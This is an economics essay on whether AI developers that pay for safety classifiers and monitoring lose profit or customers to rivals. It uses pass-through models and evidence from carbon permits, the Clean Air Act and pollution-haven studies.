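A firm passes on half of a cost increase only if its demand curve is a straight line. If the first price rises drive away the most price-sensitive customers and the rest care less about price, the firm passes on more than half, and sometimes more than the whole increase. The effect is the same whether the developer or the customer is charged. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) extends this old principle of taxation from perfectly competitive markets to markets where firms have some power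 over prices. If a government charged customers a safety fee of 60 cents per batch, the developer would therefore be about as badly off as if it had to spend 60 cents per batch on classifiers.

### When a thin margin does not mean disloyal customers

The margin rule assumes that a firm sets its price to maximise its current profit, but AI companies often don't. When xAI released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, it subsidised the price and made the model free on a popular coding app. Within a week, the model won a large share of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers to hundreds of models, according to Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the wider market shifted in May 2024, after which competition, including a price war started by the Chinese developer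 DeepSeek, drove price cuts more than technology did.

A firm that holds its price down to win customers has a thin margin for a different reason from the host's. Suppose the $10 developer cuts its price to $4 while its cost stays at $3. Its margin is now 25 percent, so the rule would put its elasticity at 4. But if its demand curve is a straight line, its true elasticity at $4 is only about 0.3, and it could pass on a 60-cent overhead and lose less than 5 percent of its sales. It may still refuse to, because it cut the price to gain customers, and then the overhead takes 60 percent of its gross profit. The profit formula holds whatever the firm's reasons for its price, but the link between margin and lost customers depends on those reasons.

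Direct estimates of elasticity in AI are still rough. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, compared models by price and found that a price 10 percent lower went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. Expensive models tend to be better, so the study compares good models at high prices with weak models at low ones. A developer that raised the price of the same model by 10 percent could therefore lose more than 1 percent of its sales. The low figure is also unlikely to be a single developer's elasticity, because a firm that wants profit now would keep raising its price while its elasticity was below 1, since it would earn more revenue while serving fewer queries.

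Demirer and colleagues controlled for quality by comparing hosts of the same open-weight model. They used daily OpenRouter data to measure how a host's usage changed when its price moved relative to other hosts' prices. Without adjusting for the model, the elasticity was 0.55. It rose to 1.08 when they compared only hosts of the same model, and was 1.11 in their preferred version. At that elasticity, a host that raised its price by 10 percent would lose about 11 percent of its usage within the short period the method captures.

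An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for companies that sell access to identical models. By the margin rule, it would mean a gross margin of 90 percent, which is hard to believe in a market where more than 20 hosts sometimes offer the same model. The most likely explanation is that customers take time to respond. A business may not notice a price change for weeks, or may put off changing its software until it has a better reason, so the response over a year would be larger than the response over a few days. The estimate has errors in other directions too. OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts, so part of the measured response isn't customers' own choice, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price.

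Hosts of the same model also differ in more than price. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) tested them on the same tasks and found almost no relation between price and accuracy, though the more expensive hosts were faster. A host that raised its price a little to pay for safeguards would therefore keep some customers, such as those who need speed. Its elasticity is probably between the short-run 1.1 and the invented host's 6.7, but nobody has measured it.

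Prices also change less often than the theory assumes. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by usage, closed models on OpenRouter (those that only their developers and licensed partners can offer) changed price in about 1 percent of weeks, compared with roughly 10 percent for open models. A developer that adds a classifier to a closed model after release will probably absorb the cost until it releases its next model, so the profit formula for an unchanged price fits those months better.

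### When compute is scarce

So far the developer has been able to rent more chips whenever it needed them for safeguards. If it can't, each unit of compute it uses for a classifier leaves one less for answering customers.

Suppose the developer has enough chips to serve 120 batches and could sell all of them at $10. With a 20 percent overhead, the same chips serve only 100. It sells 16.7 percent less, and in general the loss of sales is h/(1 + h). It still pays for all the chips, so revenue falls from $1,200 to $1,000 while the bill stays at $360. Gross profit falls from $840 to $640, or by 24 percent, compared with 8.6 percent when it could rent more. The formula becomes

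share of profit lost = h / ((1 + h)m)

A compute shortage greatly increases the developer's loss because each batch it gives up would have brought in $10, while the extra chips would have cost 60 cents per batch. The host's loss hardly changes, at 111 percent of its profit instead of 113, because its price is barely above what it pays for chips. High margins therefore help a developer absorb the price of compute but don't protect it from a shortage. At a 1 percent overhead, the developer loses 1.4 percent of its profit in a shortage, which is more than three times what it loses without one but still small.

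A developer that is turning customers away can raise its price and lose few sales at first, because waiting customers would replace those who left. The extra revenue would cover some of the safety cost, but it isn't really compensation for that cost, because the developer could have charged more without the safeguards too.

A developer can also take the compute for safety from research. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If safety compute raised the cost of serving customers by 20 percent, the increase would be less than 7 percent of the total compute bill. Anthropic could cover that from its research budget without turning any customer away, but it would run fewer experiments, and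 a later model would be weaker or delayed. Its market share could hold steady until then. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal research likewise uses compute that could go to experiments.

There is good evidence of a compute shortage during 2026 and some recent evidence that it is easing. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, reported by the analyst Nick Patience, 62 percent of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini. However, the survey counted plan allowances as well as capacity caps, and a developer may set allowances simply to charge heavy users more.

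By the end of that month, Anthropic was returning chips and SpaceX had cut the rent on its Nvidia Blackwell chips by more than a quarter, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. If rents keep falling and developers can get the chips they want, the ordinary profit formula will apply again. But a developer could return one type of chip while it is short of another, so the returns alone don't prove that Anthropic had spare compute.

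### When rivals pay too

All the losses above apply when rivals' costs and prices stay the same. If rivals bear the same safety cost, they want to raise their prices too, and customers have less reason to leave.

A small model shows how large the difference can be. Two identical developers each charge $10 and have a $3 serving cost. Demand is a straight line, each developer chooses its best price given the other's, and a share d of the customers who leave one of them over price go to the other. The model then gives

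pass-through when one firm pays = 2 / (4 − d²)

pass-through when both pay = 1 / (2 − d)

If d is 0.9, meaning nine in ten departing customers go to the rival, a firm that alone pays the added cost passes on 63 percent of it, and if both firms pay, each passes on 91 percent. The table applies these rates to a 20 percent overhead, and does the same for two identical hosts that each charge $1 and have a cost of 85 cents.

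| Firm | Who bears the cost | New price | Change in its gross profit | Its market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | It alone | $10.38 | −6% | 48.6% |
| Developer | Both developers | $10.55 | −2% | 50% |
| Host | It alone | $1.11 | −67% | 30% |
| Host | Both hosts | $1.15 | −20% | 50% |

A developer that pays the higher cost per query alone loses about four times as much profit as it would if its rival paid it too, but it loses little market share in either case. A host that pays alone falls from half the market to less than a third. If the overhead is 1 percent, the host keeps 49 percent of the market, and the developer's share hardly changes.

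When only one developer pays for the safety compute, its rival's customers become less likely to leave, so the rival raises its price by 17 cents and its profit rises by about 5 percent. The rival's price increase also means the careful developer loses less than the 8.4 percent of profit it lost in the earlier calculation, where rivals never changed their prices.

The model is simple, and its numbers depend on the assumed shape of demand. Economists have measured pass-through in real industries, mostly for energy and pollution costs, and their estimates agree with the model's main prediction.

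In *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets*, Fabra and Reguant (2014) studied a cost that fell on a whole industry. In 2005 the European Union began to require power stations to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. Spanish generators sell electricity in frequent auctions, so the researchers could track how bids and prices changed with the cost of permits. They estimated the effect both directly from prices and with a model of how generators bid to maximize profit. They found that generators passed on about 80 percent of the cost, on average, through higher prices.

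Permits at the time were mostly free, but a generator that burned coal used up permits it could otherwise have sold, so it included their value in its bid. A developer short of chips should likewise value the compute a classifier uses at what a customer would have paid for it. *Emission Costs in Electricity Markets*, a summary by Fabra's university, UC3M in Madrid, describes the outcome for generators as a windfall profit equal to 80 percent of the emissions costs.

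Electricity generators can pass on more of a cost increase because people use almost as much electricity when the price rises and because generators submit new bids all the time. AI developers change their list prices far less often. Even in Spain, though, a generator did not always recover its own cost. When a gas plant set the market price, the price rose by about that plant's permit cost. A coal plant emits roughly twice as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity, so it had to absorb the rest of its own permit cost. Similarly, if all developers must run classifiers but one runs much heavier ones, it can expect to recover roughly what its rivals spend but not the excess.

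Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker (2020), in *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing*, studied six industries between 1972 and 1997. They took each plant's prices and quantities from the US census of manufactures and calculated its marginal cost from its price and estimated markup. Many things that change marginal cost also affect price in other ways, so they used only the changes that came from fuel prices. When the national price of coal rose, for example, electricity became more expensive in states that generated it from coal, and plants there faced higher costs than similar plants elsewhere.

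On average, a $1 increase in marginal cost raised the price by about 70 cents. The industries varied a great deal.

| Industry | Average markup over marginal cost | Price increase per $1 of extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cement | 130% | $1.78 |
| Boxes | 47% | $1.42 |
| Plywood | 48% | $1.02 |
| Bread | 20% | $0.82 |
| Concrete | 12% | $0.80 |
| Gasoline | 11% | $0.36 |

The bread and gasoline figures are less reliable, because fuel prices predicted those plants' costs only weakly. Pass-through above $1 can happen in an industry with few firms. All of them would earn more if each sold a little less and let the price rise, but none wants to cut its sales alone. A cost increase makes them all cut back at once. Profit can even go up if the price rises enough to cover both the added cost and the lost sales.

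High-markup industries passed on more of their cost increases, which suggests that high-margin AI developers would pass on more of a shared safety cost than hosts would. But part of this pattern comes from the method. Ganapati and colleagues measured the percentage change in price for each one percent change in cost, then multiplied it by the markup to convert the result to dollars. Plywood and concrete had nearly the same percentage response (0.69 and 0.71), so their dollar figures differ almost entirely because of the markup.

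The study also doesn't show whether firms pass on more of a cost increase they share with competitors than of one they face alone, because it did not separate a plant's own costs from its competitors' costs. A rise in a state's electricity price affects a plant and its neighbours, but not competitors in other states. A second version of the analysis used differences between industries, so that a rise in the price of coal affects every cement plant in the country. Pass-through was lower in that version, at 59 cents compared with 71 to 83 cents in the version based on states, although it might be expected to be higher when more competitors share the increase.

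Muehlegger and Sweeney (2022), in *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, made the comparison directly, using American oil refineries during the fracking boom. New wells in the middle of the country produced crude oil faster than pipelines could carry it away, so refineries with access to that oil paid less for crude than others. The world price of oil was also changing, which let the researchers separate cost changes specific to one refiner from those shared across its region and those shared across the whole industry. Refiners passed on to their customers almost none of the changes in their own costs but almost all of the industry-wide changes.

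This may help explain why earlier studies of the same fuel disagreed. A study that compares refineries in the same year removes any costs they share, so it tends to find low pass-through. Ganapati and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find the 36 cents for gasoline, although the weak link between fuel prices and costs could also explain that figure.

AI developers should be able to pass on more of a cost their competitors don't bear than refiners can. One refinery's gasoline is nearly identical to another's, so a refiner that charges more than the going price sells very little. Leading AI models differ in ways customers care about. For instance, Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet models on OpenRouter took usage mostly from older versions of Sonnet, not from other companies' models. Companies that host the same open-weight model are much more like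 refiners.

The refinery result also suggests that a developer that drops its classifiers may not undercut its rivals by much. Most of the unusual crude costs during the fracking boom were low, and refiners with cheap crude largely kept the savings instead of cutting their prices. If classifiers account for 5 percent of a $3 serving cost, a developer that removes them saves 15 cents on a $10 sale. It could cut its price by 1.5 percent, but that would attract few customers if their price elasticity is near 1.4, so it would probably do better to keep most of the money. Its careful rivals would then lose few customers over price, though they would face a competitor with a little more to spend on its next model.

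## Did pollution-control costs reduce firms' output and market share?

They did in the United States, where factories under stricter air rules grew more slowly than similar factories under looser ones and, on average, produced less from the same inputs. Economists detected no such loss among European firms that had to hold permits for their carbon emissions. The size of the cost probably explains part of the difference, and other cases suggest that it also matters whether a firm's rivals have to pay.

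### Why early studies found so little

*Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) identified more than a hundred studies relevant to whether environmental rules harmed competitiveness, and found little evidence that they had done much harm. The estimated effects on exports, trade flows and plant location were small, statistically insignificant or sensitive to how researchers set up their models. Many people had suspected a link between U.S. pollution-control spending, which totaled more than $1 trillion from 1970 to the early 1990s, and the country's shift from roughly balanced trade to a chronic deficit over the same period.

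One explanation is that the costs were small. In 1991, American manufacturers spent 0.62 percent of the value of their shipments on running pollution controls. The figure was 1.8 percent in petroleum and coal products, 1.5 percent in metals, and 0.15 percent in printing and publishing. Differences in wages or energy prices could easily outweigh costs of that size. The difference in pollution-control costs between countries was smaller still, because other rich countries had similar rules. By one set of figures, spending on pollution control was 1.4 percent of GDP in the United States in 1990 and 1.6 percent in West Germany.

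As a share of revenue, AI safety costs span a wider range than pollution-control costs did. For the developer that charges $10 for queries that cost $3 to serve, a 1 percent safety overhead equals 0.3 percent of revenue, about what furniture makers spent on running pollution controls. A 20 percent overhead equals 6 percent of revenue, more than three times the petroleum industry's share. The pollution evidence therefore applies much better to costs like those of Anthropic's latest classifiers than to the cost of monitoring as heavy as OpenAI's applied to every query.

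Small costs should still have some effect, though. In *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, Levinson and Taylor thought stricter rules probably had some effect, and noted that the early studies often produced counterintuitive results. This suggests that the studies' comparisons were flawed.

The most likely source of error is that strict rules tend to fall on places and industries that are already dirty. Suppose a county with ten steel mills has bad air, comes under strict rules and loses one mill, while a county with two mills keeps its loose rules. A researcher who compares only the later counts sees nine mills under strict rules and two under loose ones, and misses the loss. Differences in wealth can also distort the comparison. One study found that American states with strict environmental laws had slightly better economic growth, but Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that poor states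 with no prospect of growth may avoid passing such laws.

### Strict counties and loose counties

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 made a much better comparison possible. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national limits for four air pollutants and each year classed every county as meeting or failing each limit. In a county that failed a limit, a factory that emitted the pollutant had to install state-of-the-art control equipment when it made a substantial investment. From 1977 it also had to offset any new emissions with cuts at another source in the same county. States also set emission limits for existing factories in these counties. In counties that met the limit, the rules for large investments were looser, and small investments and existing factories were essentially unregulated. Factories that didn't emit the pollutant were exempt in every county.

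*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone 2002) combined the county classifications with 1.75 million factory records from the manufacturing censuses of 1967 to 1987. It compared each factory's growth when its county was failing with its growth when the county was not. It also compared that growth with the growth of factories in the same industry elsewhere, so that an oil crisis that hurt every steelmaker would not look like an effect of the rules, and with that of non-polluting factories in the same county, to remove the effect of local recessions. Wind can carry air pollution for hundreds of miles, so some counties failed because of smog that their own factories had not produced, which made these comparisons more reliable.

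Between 1972 and 1987, polluting industries in the failing counties lost ground to those in the other counties on all three of his measures.

| Measure | Estimated relative loss | 95 percent range | Loss as a share of all US manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 590,000 | Loss of 118,000 to 1,065,000 | 3.4% |
| Capital | $37 billion | Gain of $16 billion to loss of $90 billion | 6.5% |
| Output (1987 dollars) | $75 billion | Gain of $27 billion to loss of $178 billion | 3.7% |

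The job loss is clearly different from zero, but the ranges for capital and output include zero. The effects on individual factories could be much larger than these shares of all manufacturing. In counties that failed the carbon monoxide standard, employment at factories that emitted the gas grew about 16 percent less over five years than it otherwise would have. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a paper mill in a county that failed the standards for all four pollutants lost almost 29 percent of its jobs in five years.

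Greenstone found similar effects when he looked only at factories operating at both the start and the end of each five-year period. Many economists had assumed that strict rules mostly affect new factories, because existing ones can lobby for exemptions. He also checked whether polluters in failing counties were just slowing down after a boom, since booms make the air dirtier and growth often falls back afterwards. His main conclusions held when he controlled for earlier growth.

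A 16 percent loss looks large for running costs of only 1 or 2 percent of revenue. Part of the reason may be that steel and paper vary little from county to county, so buyers respond strongly to small differences in price. Customers of companies that host open-weight models might do the same. The offset rule may also have slowed growth directly, because a factory that could not find offsets could not expand at any price. A safety classifier does not limit an AI developer's growth in this way unless compute is scarce.

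### Counting the same output twice

Suppose two counties each make 100 tons of steel, and one comes under strict pollution rules. If 10 tons of production move to the other county, the county with strict rules makes 90 tons and the other makes 110. A researcher who compares them finds a gap of 20 tons, although only 10 tons moved and national output didn't fall.

Greenstone acknowledged that, for this reason, his estimates could overstate the failing counties' losses by up to a factor of two. He could not tell how much of the lost production had gone to other American counties and how much had gone abroad, but he doubted that all of it had stayed in the country. Counties often moved in and out of failing status, so a firm could not count on escaping the rules by moving within the United States, and steel and paper mills are expensive to relocate.

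Double counting is a serious problem for estimating what the Clean Air Act cost the country, but it matters much less for estimating a firm's competitive disadvantage, which depends on how the firm does relative to its rivals. If two AI developers have 100 customers each and 10 leave the careful developer for the other, the careful developer's market share falls from 50 to 45 percent. If those 10 customers stop using AI instead, its share falls only to 47.4 percent. The gap between the two developers is 20 customers in the first case and 10 in the second, and the larger gap correctly reflects a worse competitive position. But the careful developer loses 10 customers in both cases, so an estimate based on the gap can't be used directly to calculate its lost profit.

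### Less output from the same inputs

A firm can also fall behind by becoming less productive. A steel mill's scrubber and the people who run it count as inputs but make no steel, so the mill's output per unit of input should fall. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, measured this with nearly 1.2 million annual factory records from 1972 to 1993, using the same county classifications. Polluting factories that stayed open in failing counties produced 2.6 percent less from the same labour, capital, energy and materials.

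The researchers thought the true loss was larger than their estimate, partly because they had to measure output by revenue. A factory that raises its price can keep its revenue up while producing less. Ready-mixed concrete was one industry where they could also measure physical quantities. In failing counties, revenue for a given amount of input fell by only 0.6 percent, but prices rose by 2.7 percent, so the quantity of concrete produced for the same input fell by about 3.3 percent. That fall in quantity just misses the usual standards of statistical significance. The sample also left out factories that closed. In a typical year 3.7 percent of factories closed, and the rules raised the rate for polluters in failing counties by 0.4 percentage points.

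Correcting for both problems raises the estimated productivity loss from 2.6 percent to 4.8 percent, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars. Greenstone and colleagues put this at 8.8 percent of manufacturing profits. The corrected figure is a reasonable measure of lost output, but it overstates the firms' own losses, because a firm that raises its price recovers some of the money from its customers. The uncorrected 2.6 percent, which is about $11 billion a year or just under 5 percent of manufacturing profits, is a better guide to the finances of a factory that stayed open. Manufacturing profits here include those of many firms that the rules hardly affected, so affected firms lost a larger share of theirs.

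The losses also lasted. Among factories tracked for at least three years, being in a failing county reduced productivity by 1.7 percent counting only the current year's effect, and by 3.1 percent including the effects of the previous two years. Three years is too short to show whether the disadvantage eventually disappears, but the factories showed no sign of adjusting quickly.

The change in productivity varied greatly by industry. Organic chemical plants lost about 17 percent of their productivity, oil refineries and steel mills showed no clear change, and paper mills gained 2.5 percent. Yet the earlier study implied heavy job losses at paper mills, so lower productivity can't have been the only way the rules held factories back. This is another reason to suspect that the limits on expansion also held them back.

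### Los Angeles refineries and American cement

The best-known evidence that strict rules need not hurt productivity comes from oil refineries around Los Angeles, which faced some of the toughest air rules in the country. *Environmental Regulation and Productivity* (Berman and Bui, 1998) identified 11 local rules that affected these refineries and when each took effect. A refinery spent about $3 million on control equipment to comply with a new rule and another $5 million when regulators tightened one. The study compared the refineries' productivity with that of refineries elsewhere, using detailed census data on the products each refinery made and the oil it bought.

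Between 1987 and 1992, when many of the rules took effect, productivity rose by 3 percentage points at the Los Angeles refineries and fell by 2 points nationally. The relative gain of 5 points has a standard error of 7, so the data are compatible with a loss of up to about 9 points or a gain of up to about 19. Berman and Bui still argued that the gain was real, citing plant managers and engineers who said that redesigning their processes to comply, for instance by generating electricity from waste gases, had saved money.

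Over the longer period from 1982 to 1992, the Los Angeles refineries gained only 1 point, and the rest of their relative improvement came from a 4-point decline nationally. This evidence casts doubt on a large, lasting loss but does not establish a gain. *Environmental Regulation, Abatement, and Productivity*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that pollution control substantially reduced productivity at refineries and paper mills across the country between 1974 and 2000, although the losses slowly shrank.

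*Environmental Regulation and Labor Demand* (Berman and Bui, 1997) found no evidence that pollution rules in the Los Angeles area had reduced refinery employment, closed plants or deterred new ones, even though the refineries had spent heavily to comply. This may be because they sold mostly to the local market, where their competitors had to follow the same rules, which made compliance a common cost. The Los Angeles results are therefore weak evidence about an AI developer that runs safeguards when its competitors do not.

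Existing firms can even gain from a cost that falls on everyone. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied how the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act affected American makers of Portland cement. Ryan modelled how cement companies decide over time whether to enter the market, expand or leave. The usual method, asking engineers what compliance costs each plant, makes every existing plant look worse off.

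Ryan found that the amendments had significantly raised the sunk cost of entry, the money a company must spend to start up and can't recover if it fails. Existing companies faced fewer new competitors and benefited at their customers' expense, whereas the conventional analysis wrongly showed these companies losing. Ryan estimated the total loss to buyers and sellers of cement at between $810 million and $3.2 billion.

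This is consistent with Greenstone's finding that existing factories suffered too. The factories he studied competed with others in counties with looser rules, whereas a new cement company could not avoid the higher cost of entry. A law that required every AI developer to build and test classifiers before selling a model could similarly protect companies that already have them. A developer that builds classifiers voluntarily doesn't get this protection, because a newcomer can sell a model without them.

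### Europe's carbon market

The European Union's carbon market covers power stations and factories above certain size limits, so economists can compare the firms it covers with similar firms whose plants are below the limits.

*The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system on carbon emissions and economic performance* (Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, 2023) used data from plants in four countries to estimate the scheme's effect on emissions, and company accounts from across the whole carbon market to estimate its effect on business. Between 2005 and 2012 the scheme cut emissions by about 10 percent, with no sign of harm to profits or employment. Regulated firms' revenue and fixed assets grew relative to those of comparison firms.

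*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin, Muûls and Wagner, 2024) found a similar result using government data on French manufacturers. Firms in the scheme cut emissions by 14 to 16 percent, with no detectable fall in economic activity.

Free permits are one likely reason. Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, receives free permits for 90,000 and can buy or sell permits at €10 each. It pays €100,000 for the other 10,000 tonnes, instead of the €1 million it would pay without free permits. But a free permit is worth its market price, as it was to the Spanish generators, so the factory still has a reason to pollute less. If it cuts its emissions to 85,000 tonnes, it can sell the 5,000 permits left over for €50,000.

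Permits were also cheap for much of the period. Governments issued too many at first, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007. The price recovered, but then the recession reduced industrial production and therefore demand for permits. By 2012 the price was below €10. The two studies are good evidence that a modest carbon cost did little damage, but they are not good evidence that a high cost would be harmless.

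Cheap permits can't be the whole explanation, because firms cut their emissions by a tenth or more. Colmer and colleagues suggest that firms bought equipment that used less energy, a one-time expense that lowered their running costs. The European scheme also let firms choose how to cut emissions, or buy permits if cutting was too expensive, whereas the American rules often required specific equipment. Jaffe and colleagues had expected flexible rules to achieve the same reduction at lower cost, because the firms that can cut emissions most cheaply then make most of the cuts.

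An AI developer that adopts safeguards voluntarily has much of the same flexibility. It can replace a classifier with a probe as soon as the probe works well enough. But it receives nothing like a free permit, so it bears the full cost of the compute its safeguards use.

### Costs that don't appear in the pollution accounts

Most figures for pollution-control spending come from surveys that ask managers how much they spent because of environmental rules, which is hard to work out. If a factory replaces an old boiler with one that is both cleaner and more efficient, its manager has to guess how much of the price to count. It is also hard to decide how much of managers' time to include. The two refineries that Berman and Bui visited sometimes reduced pollution by buying better crude oil and did not report the extra expense. If a plant closes to avoid the cost of new equipment, the surveys normally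 record no spending.

Joshi, Krishnan and Lave (2001) tried to measure these omissions in *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation*, a study of 55 American steel mills. When a mill's reported environmental costs rose by $1, its total costs rose by $10 to $11, so $9 to $10 of the increase was in accounts not labelled environmental.

If that ratio held for all environmental spending, the true cost to metal producers in 1991 would have been 15 percent of revenue, ten times the 1.5 percent they reported in running costs. The steel estimate applies only to an extra dollar of spending, so the average could be much lower. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the productivity study by Greenstone and colleagues, which found that steel mills in failing counties did no worse than the rest, although that study looked only at the effect of the carbon monoxide rules on steel.

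An earlier estimate of large hidden costs had already shrunk when tested with better methods. Jaffe and colleagues describe how the economists Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian first found that factories lost $3 to $4 of output for every dollar they spent on pollution control. The economists compared productivity with pollution spending as a share of value added, which is roughly the value of a factory's output minus the cost of its materials. If a survey understated a factory's value added, its productivity looked too low and its pollution spending share looked too high, so the two could appear linked even if they weren't. With a method less exposed to this error, the estimated loss fell to about $1.50. When Gray and Shadbegian compared each factory only with itself over time, the loss was not significantly more than the dollar spent.

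Comparing a factory with itself matters because badly run factories may both spend more on pollution control and produce less, without one causing the other. *The Cost of Environmental Protection* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2001) examined several large manufacturing industries and found that an extra dollar of reported spending appeared to raise total costs by less than a dollar. This suggests that some of the money also paid for things the factories could use. The study is better evidence for manufacturing in general than a study of steel mills alone, but particular industries could still have high hidden costs beyond their reported spending.

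Figures for AI safety overhead cover only compute, so they can similarly miss costs such as engineers' time, slower answers and customers who leave after a refusal. If the total cost were ten times the measured cost, as in the steel mills, a 1 percent compute overhead would reduce gross profit by 4.3 percent for the developer with a 70 percent margin and by 57 percent for the host with a 15 percent margin.

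## Did those costs drive production elsewhere?

Some production did move, but the average effect on trade was small. Strict air rules in some American counties reduced openings of polluting plants by between a quarter and almost half, and battery recycling shifted to Mexico after the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead. Researchers found no sign that Europe's carbon market had moved production abroad. The effect depends largely on how easily an industry can move. Because data centres are hard to move but customers can easily send their queries elsewhere, a careful AI developer is more likely to lose customers to another supplier than to see its industry leave the country.

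### An effect and a hypothesis

When one place tightens its pollution rules, some production or trade may shift towards places with weaker rules, which economists call the pollution haven effect. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that weak rules determine where polluting industry locates, so that once trade barriers fall, it gathers in the countries with the loosest rules. The effect can occur even if the hypothesis is false. For example, a steel company might move a tenth of its production abroad because of a new rule, while ore, wages and distance to customers still determine where most steel is made.

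Taylor's *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* traces the debate to the early 1990s. The North American Free Trade Agreement had put firms in the tightly regulated United States and Canada into direct competition with firms in Mexico, where the rules were lax. Critics expected an environmental disaster there.

Stricter pollution rules seem to have changed American trade a little between 1977 and 1986 without determining its overall pattern. Levinson and Taylor ranked American industries by their spending on pollution control, which was 0.12 percent of value added in the 20 cleanest and 4.8 percent in the 20 dirtiest. The United States tended to import clean goods from Mexico and dirty ones from Canada, probably because Mexico had cheap labour and Canada had natural resources. That pattern doesn't fit the hypothesis that pollution costs drove production elsewhere. But the industries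 whose pollution costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports (imports minus exports) from both countries, although the difference was not statistically significant for Mexico.

### New plants and foreign factories

A company deciding where to build a plant has more freedom than one that already owns a plant. *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* (Becker and Henderson, 2000) studied plant openings between 1963 and 1992, using the same kind of county classifications as Greenstone. A county's failure to meet the air standard reduced its number of new plants in polluting industries by 26 to 45 percent.

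Becker and Henderson's 1997 working paper looked at industries whose emissions help form smog, such as organic chemicals and wood furniture. The rules were strictest for new plants in counties that failed air quality standards. These plants had to install the cleanest equipment in existence, whatever it cost. Earlier studies had mostly found that rules did not affect where factories were built, partly because many did not account for what had attracted factories to the dirty counties.

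Regulators concentrated on the largest polluters, so industries with big plants lost the most plant openings, and some production also shifted to single-plant firms, which were typically much smaller. An AI law that covered only large developers could similarly send business to small hosts of open-weight models in the same country.

The 26 to 45 percent range has the same double-counting problem as Greenstone's estimates, because a plant that opens in the next county widens the gap without leaving the United States. In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, Hanna (2010) used data on American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 to test whether firms expanded foreign production in an industry when more of their American plants in that industry came under strict air rules. They did. Because of the rules, regulated firms held 5.3 percent more assets abroad and produced 9 percent more there.

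In a 2006 version of the study, Hanna calculated that these increases equalled only about 0.6 percent of multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. Some firms could escape the rules by moving to another American county, so a rule that applied equally across the country might have driven more production abroad. Heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries when they expanded, which suggests that they weren't just looking for the weakest rules.

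### When tighter rules make an industry look cleaner

Trade studies must account for reverse causation, because trade also changes the costs that researchers record. Suppose an industry has two equally large branches, one spending 10 percent of its value added on pollution control and the other 2 percent, for an average of 6 percent. New rules double both costs, which would raise the average to 12 percent if both branches stayed, but the dirtier branch moves abroad. The remaining branch now spends 4 percent. The industry's measured pollution costs therefore fall from 6 to 4 percent while imports jump, so strict rules appear to reduce imports when they actually increased them.

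Levinson and Taylor found evidence of this in American manufacturing, which had shifted towards cleaner industries since 1974. Average pollution costs would have risen further if the mix of industries had stayed the same. To correct for this effect, they predicted each industry's costs from conditions in the states where it had operated in 1977. They used those states' incomes and the pollution that other industries emitted there. Both affect how strictly a state regulates, but neither should depend on whether, for example, papermakers are losing business to Canada.

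The correction raised both estimates of how much net imports grow, as a share of American shipments, when an industry's pollution costs rise by 1 percentage point of value added.

| Trade with | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.06 points | 0.14 points |
| Canada | 0.53 points | 0.79 points |

The Canadian figures are larger mainly because the United States imported about seven times as much from Canada as from Mexico. For the average industry, pollution costs increased net imports by an amount equal to about 10 percent of the growth in two-way trade, according to the corrected estimates. For the 20 industries whose costs rose most, the same calculation gives an increase equal to more than half of the growth in trade with Mexico and about three-quarters of the growth in trade with Canada. Levinson and Taylor warned that a response estimated for average industries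 may not hold for extreme ones.

The corrected figures also depend on the assumption that the state conditions affected trade only through pollution costs, and that assumption failed a standard statistical test. Levinson and Taylor tried several other versions, all of which gave larger estimates than the uncorrected method. This is somewhat reassuring, but the versions were similar enough that they could share the same flaw. The direction of the effect is better established than its size. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four studies of American trade, including this one, that found stricter rules increased net imports.

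### Batteries that crossed the border

Net imports can rise because Americans export less, so they don't show whether foreign factories produced more. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) tracked car battery recycling in both the United States and Mexico. Recycling these batteries releases lead, which harms children's development. In 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in the air to a tenth of the old level, while Mexico left its own limit unchanged.

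Lead in the air fell sharply near the affected American plants. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly constant from 2005 to 2008, then rose fourfold between January 2009 and December 2014, according to NBER's *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* (2021). Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243 percent between 2008 and 2013, compared with 62 percent in the previous five years, and faster than in similar Mexican industries. The harm also moved to Mexico, where more babies had low birthweights within two miles of the plants, relative to areas two to four miles away.

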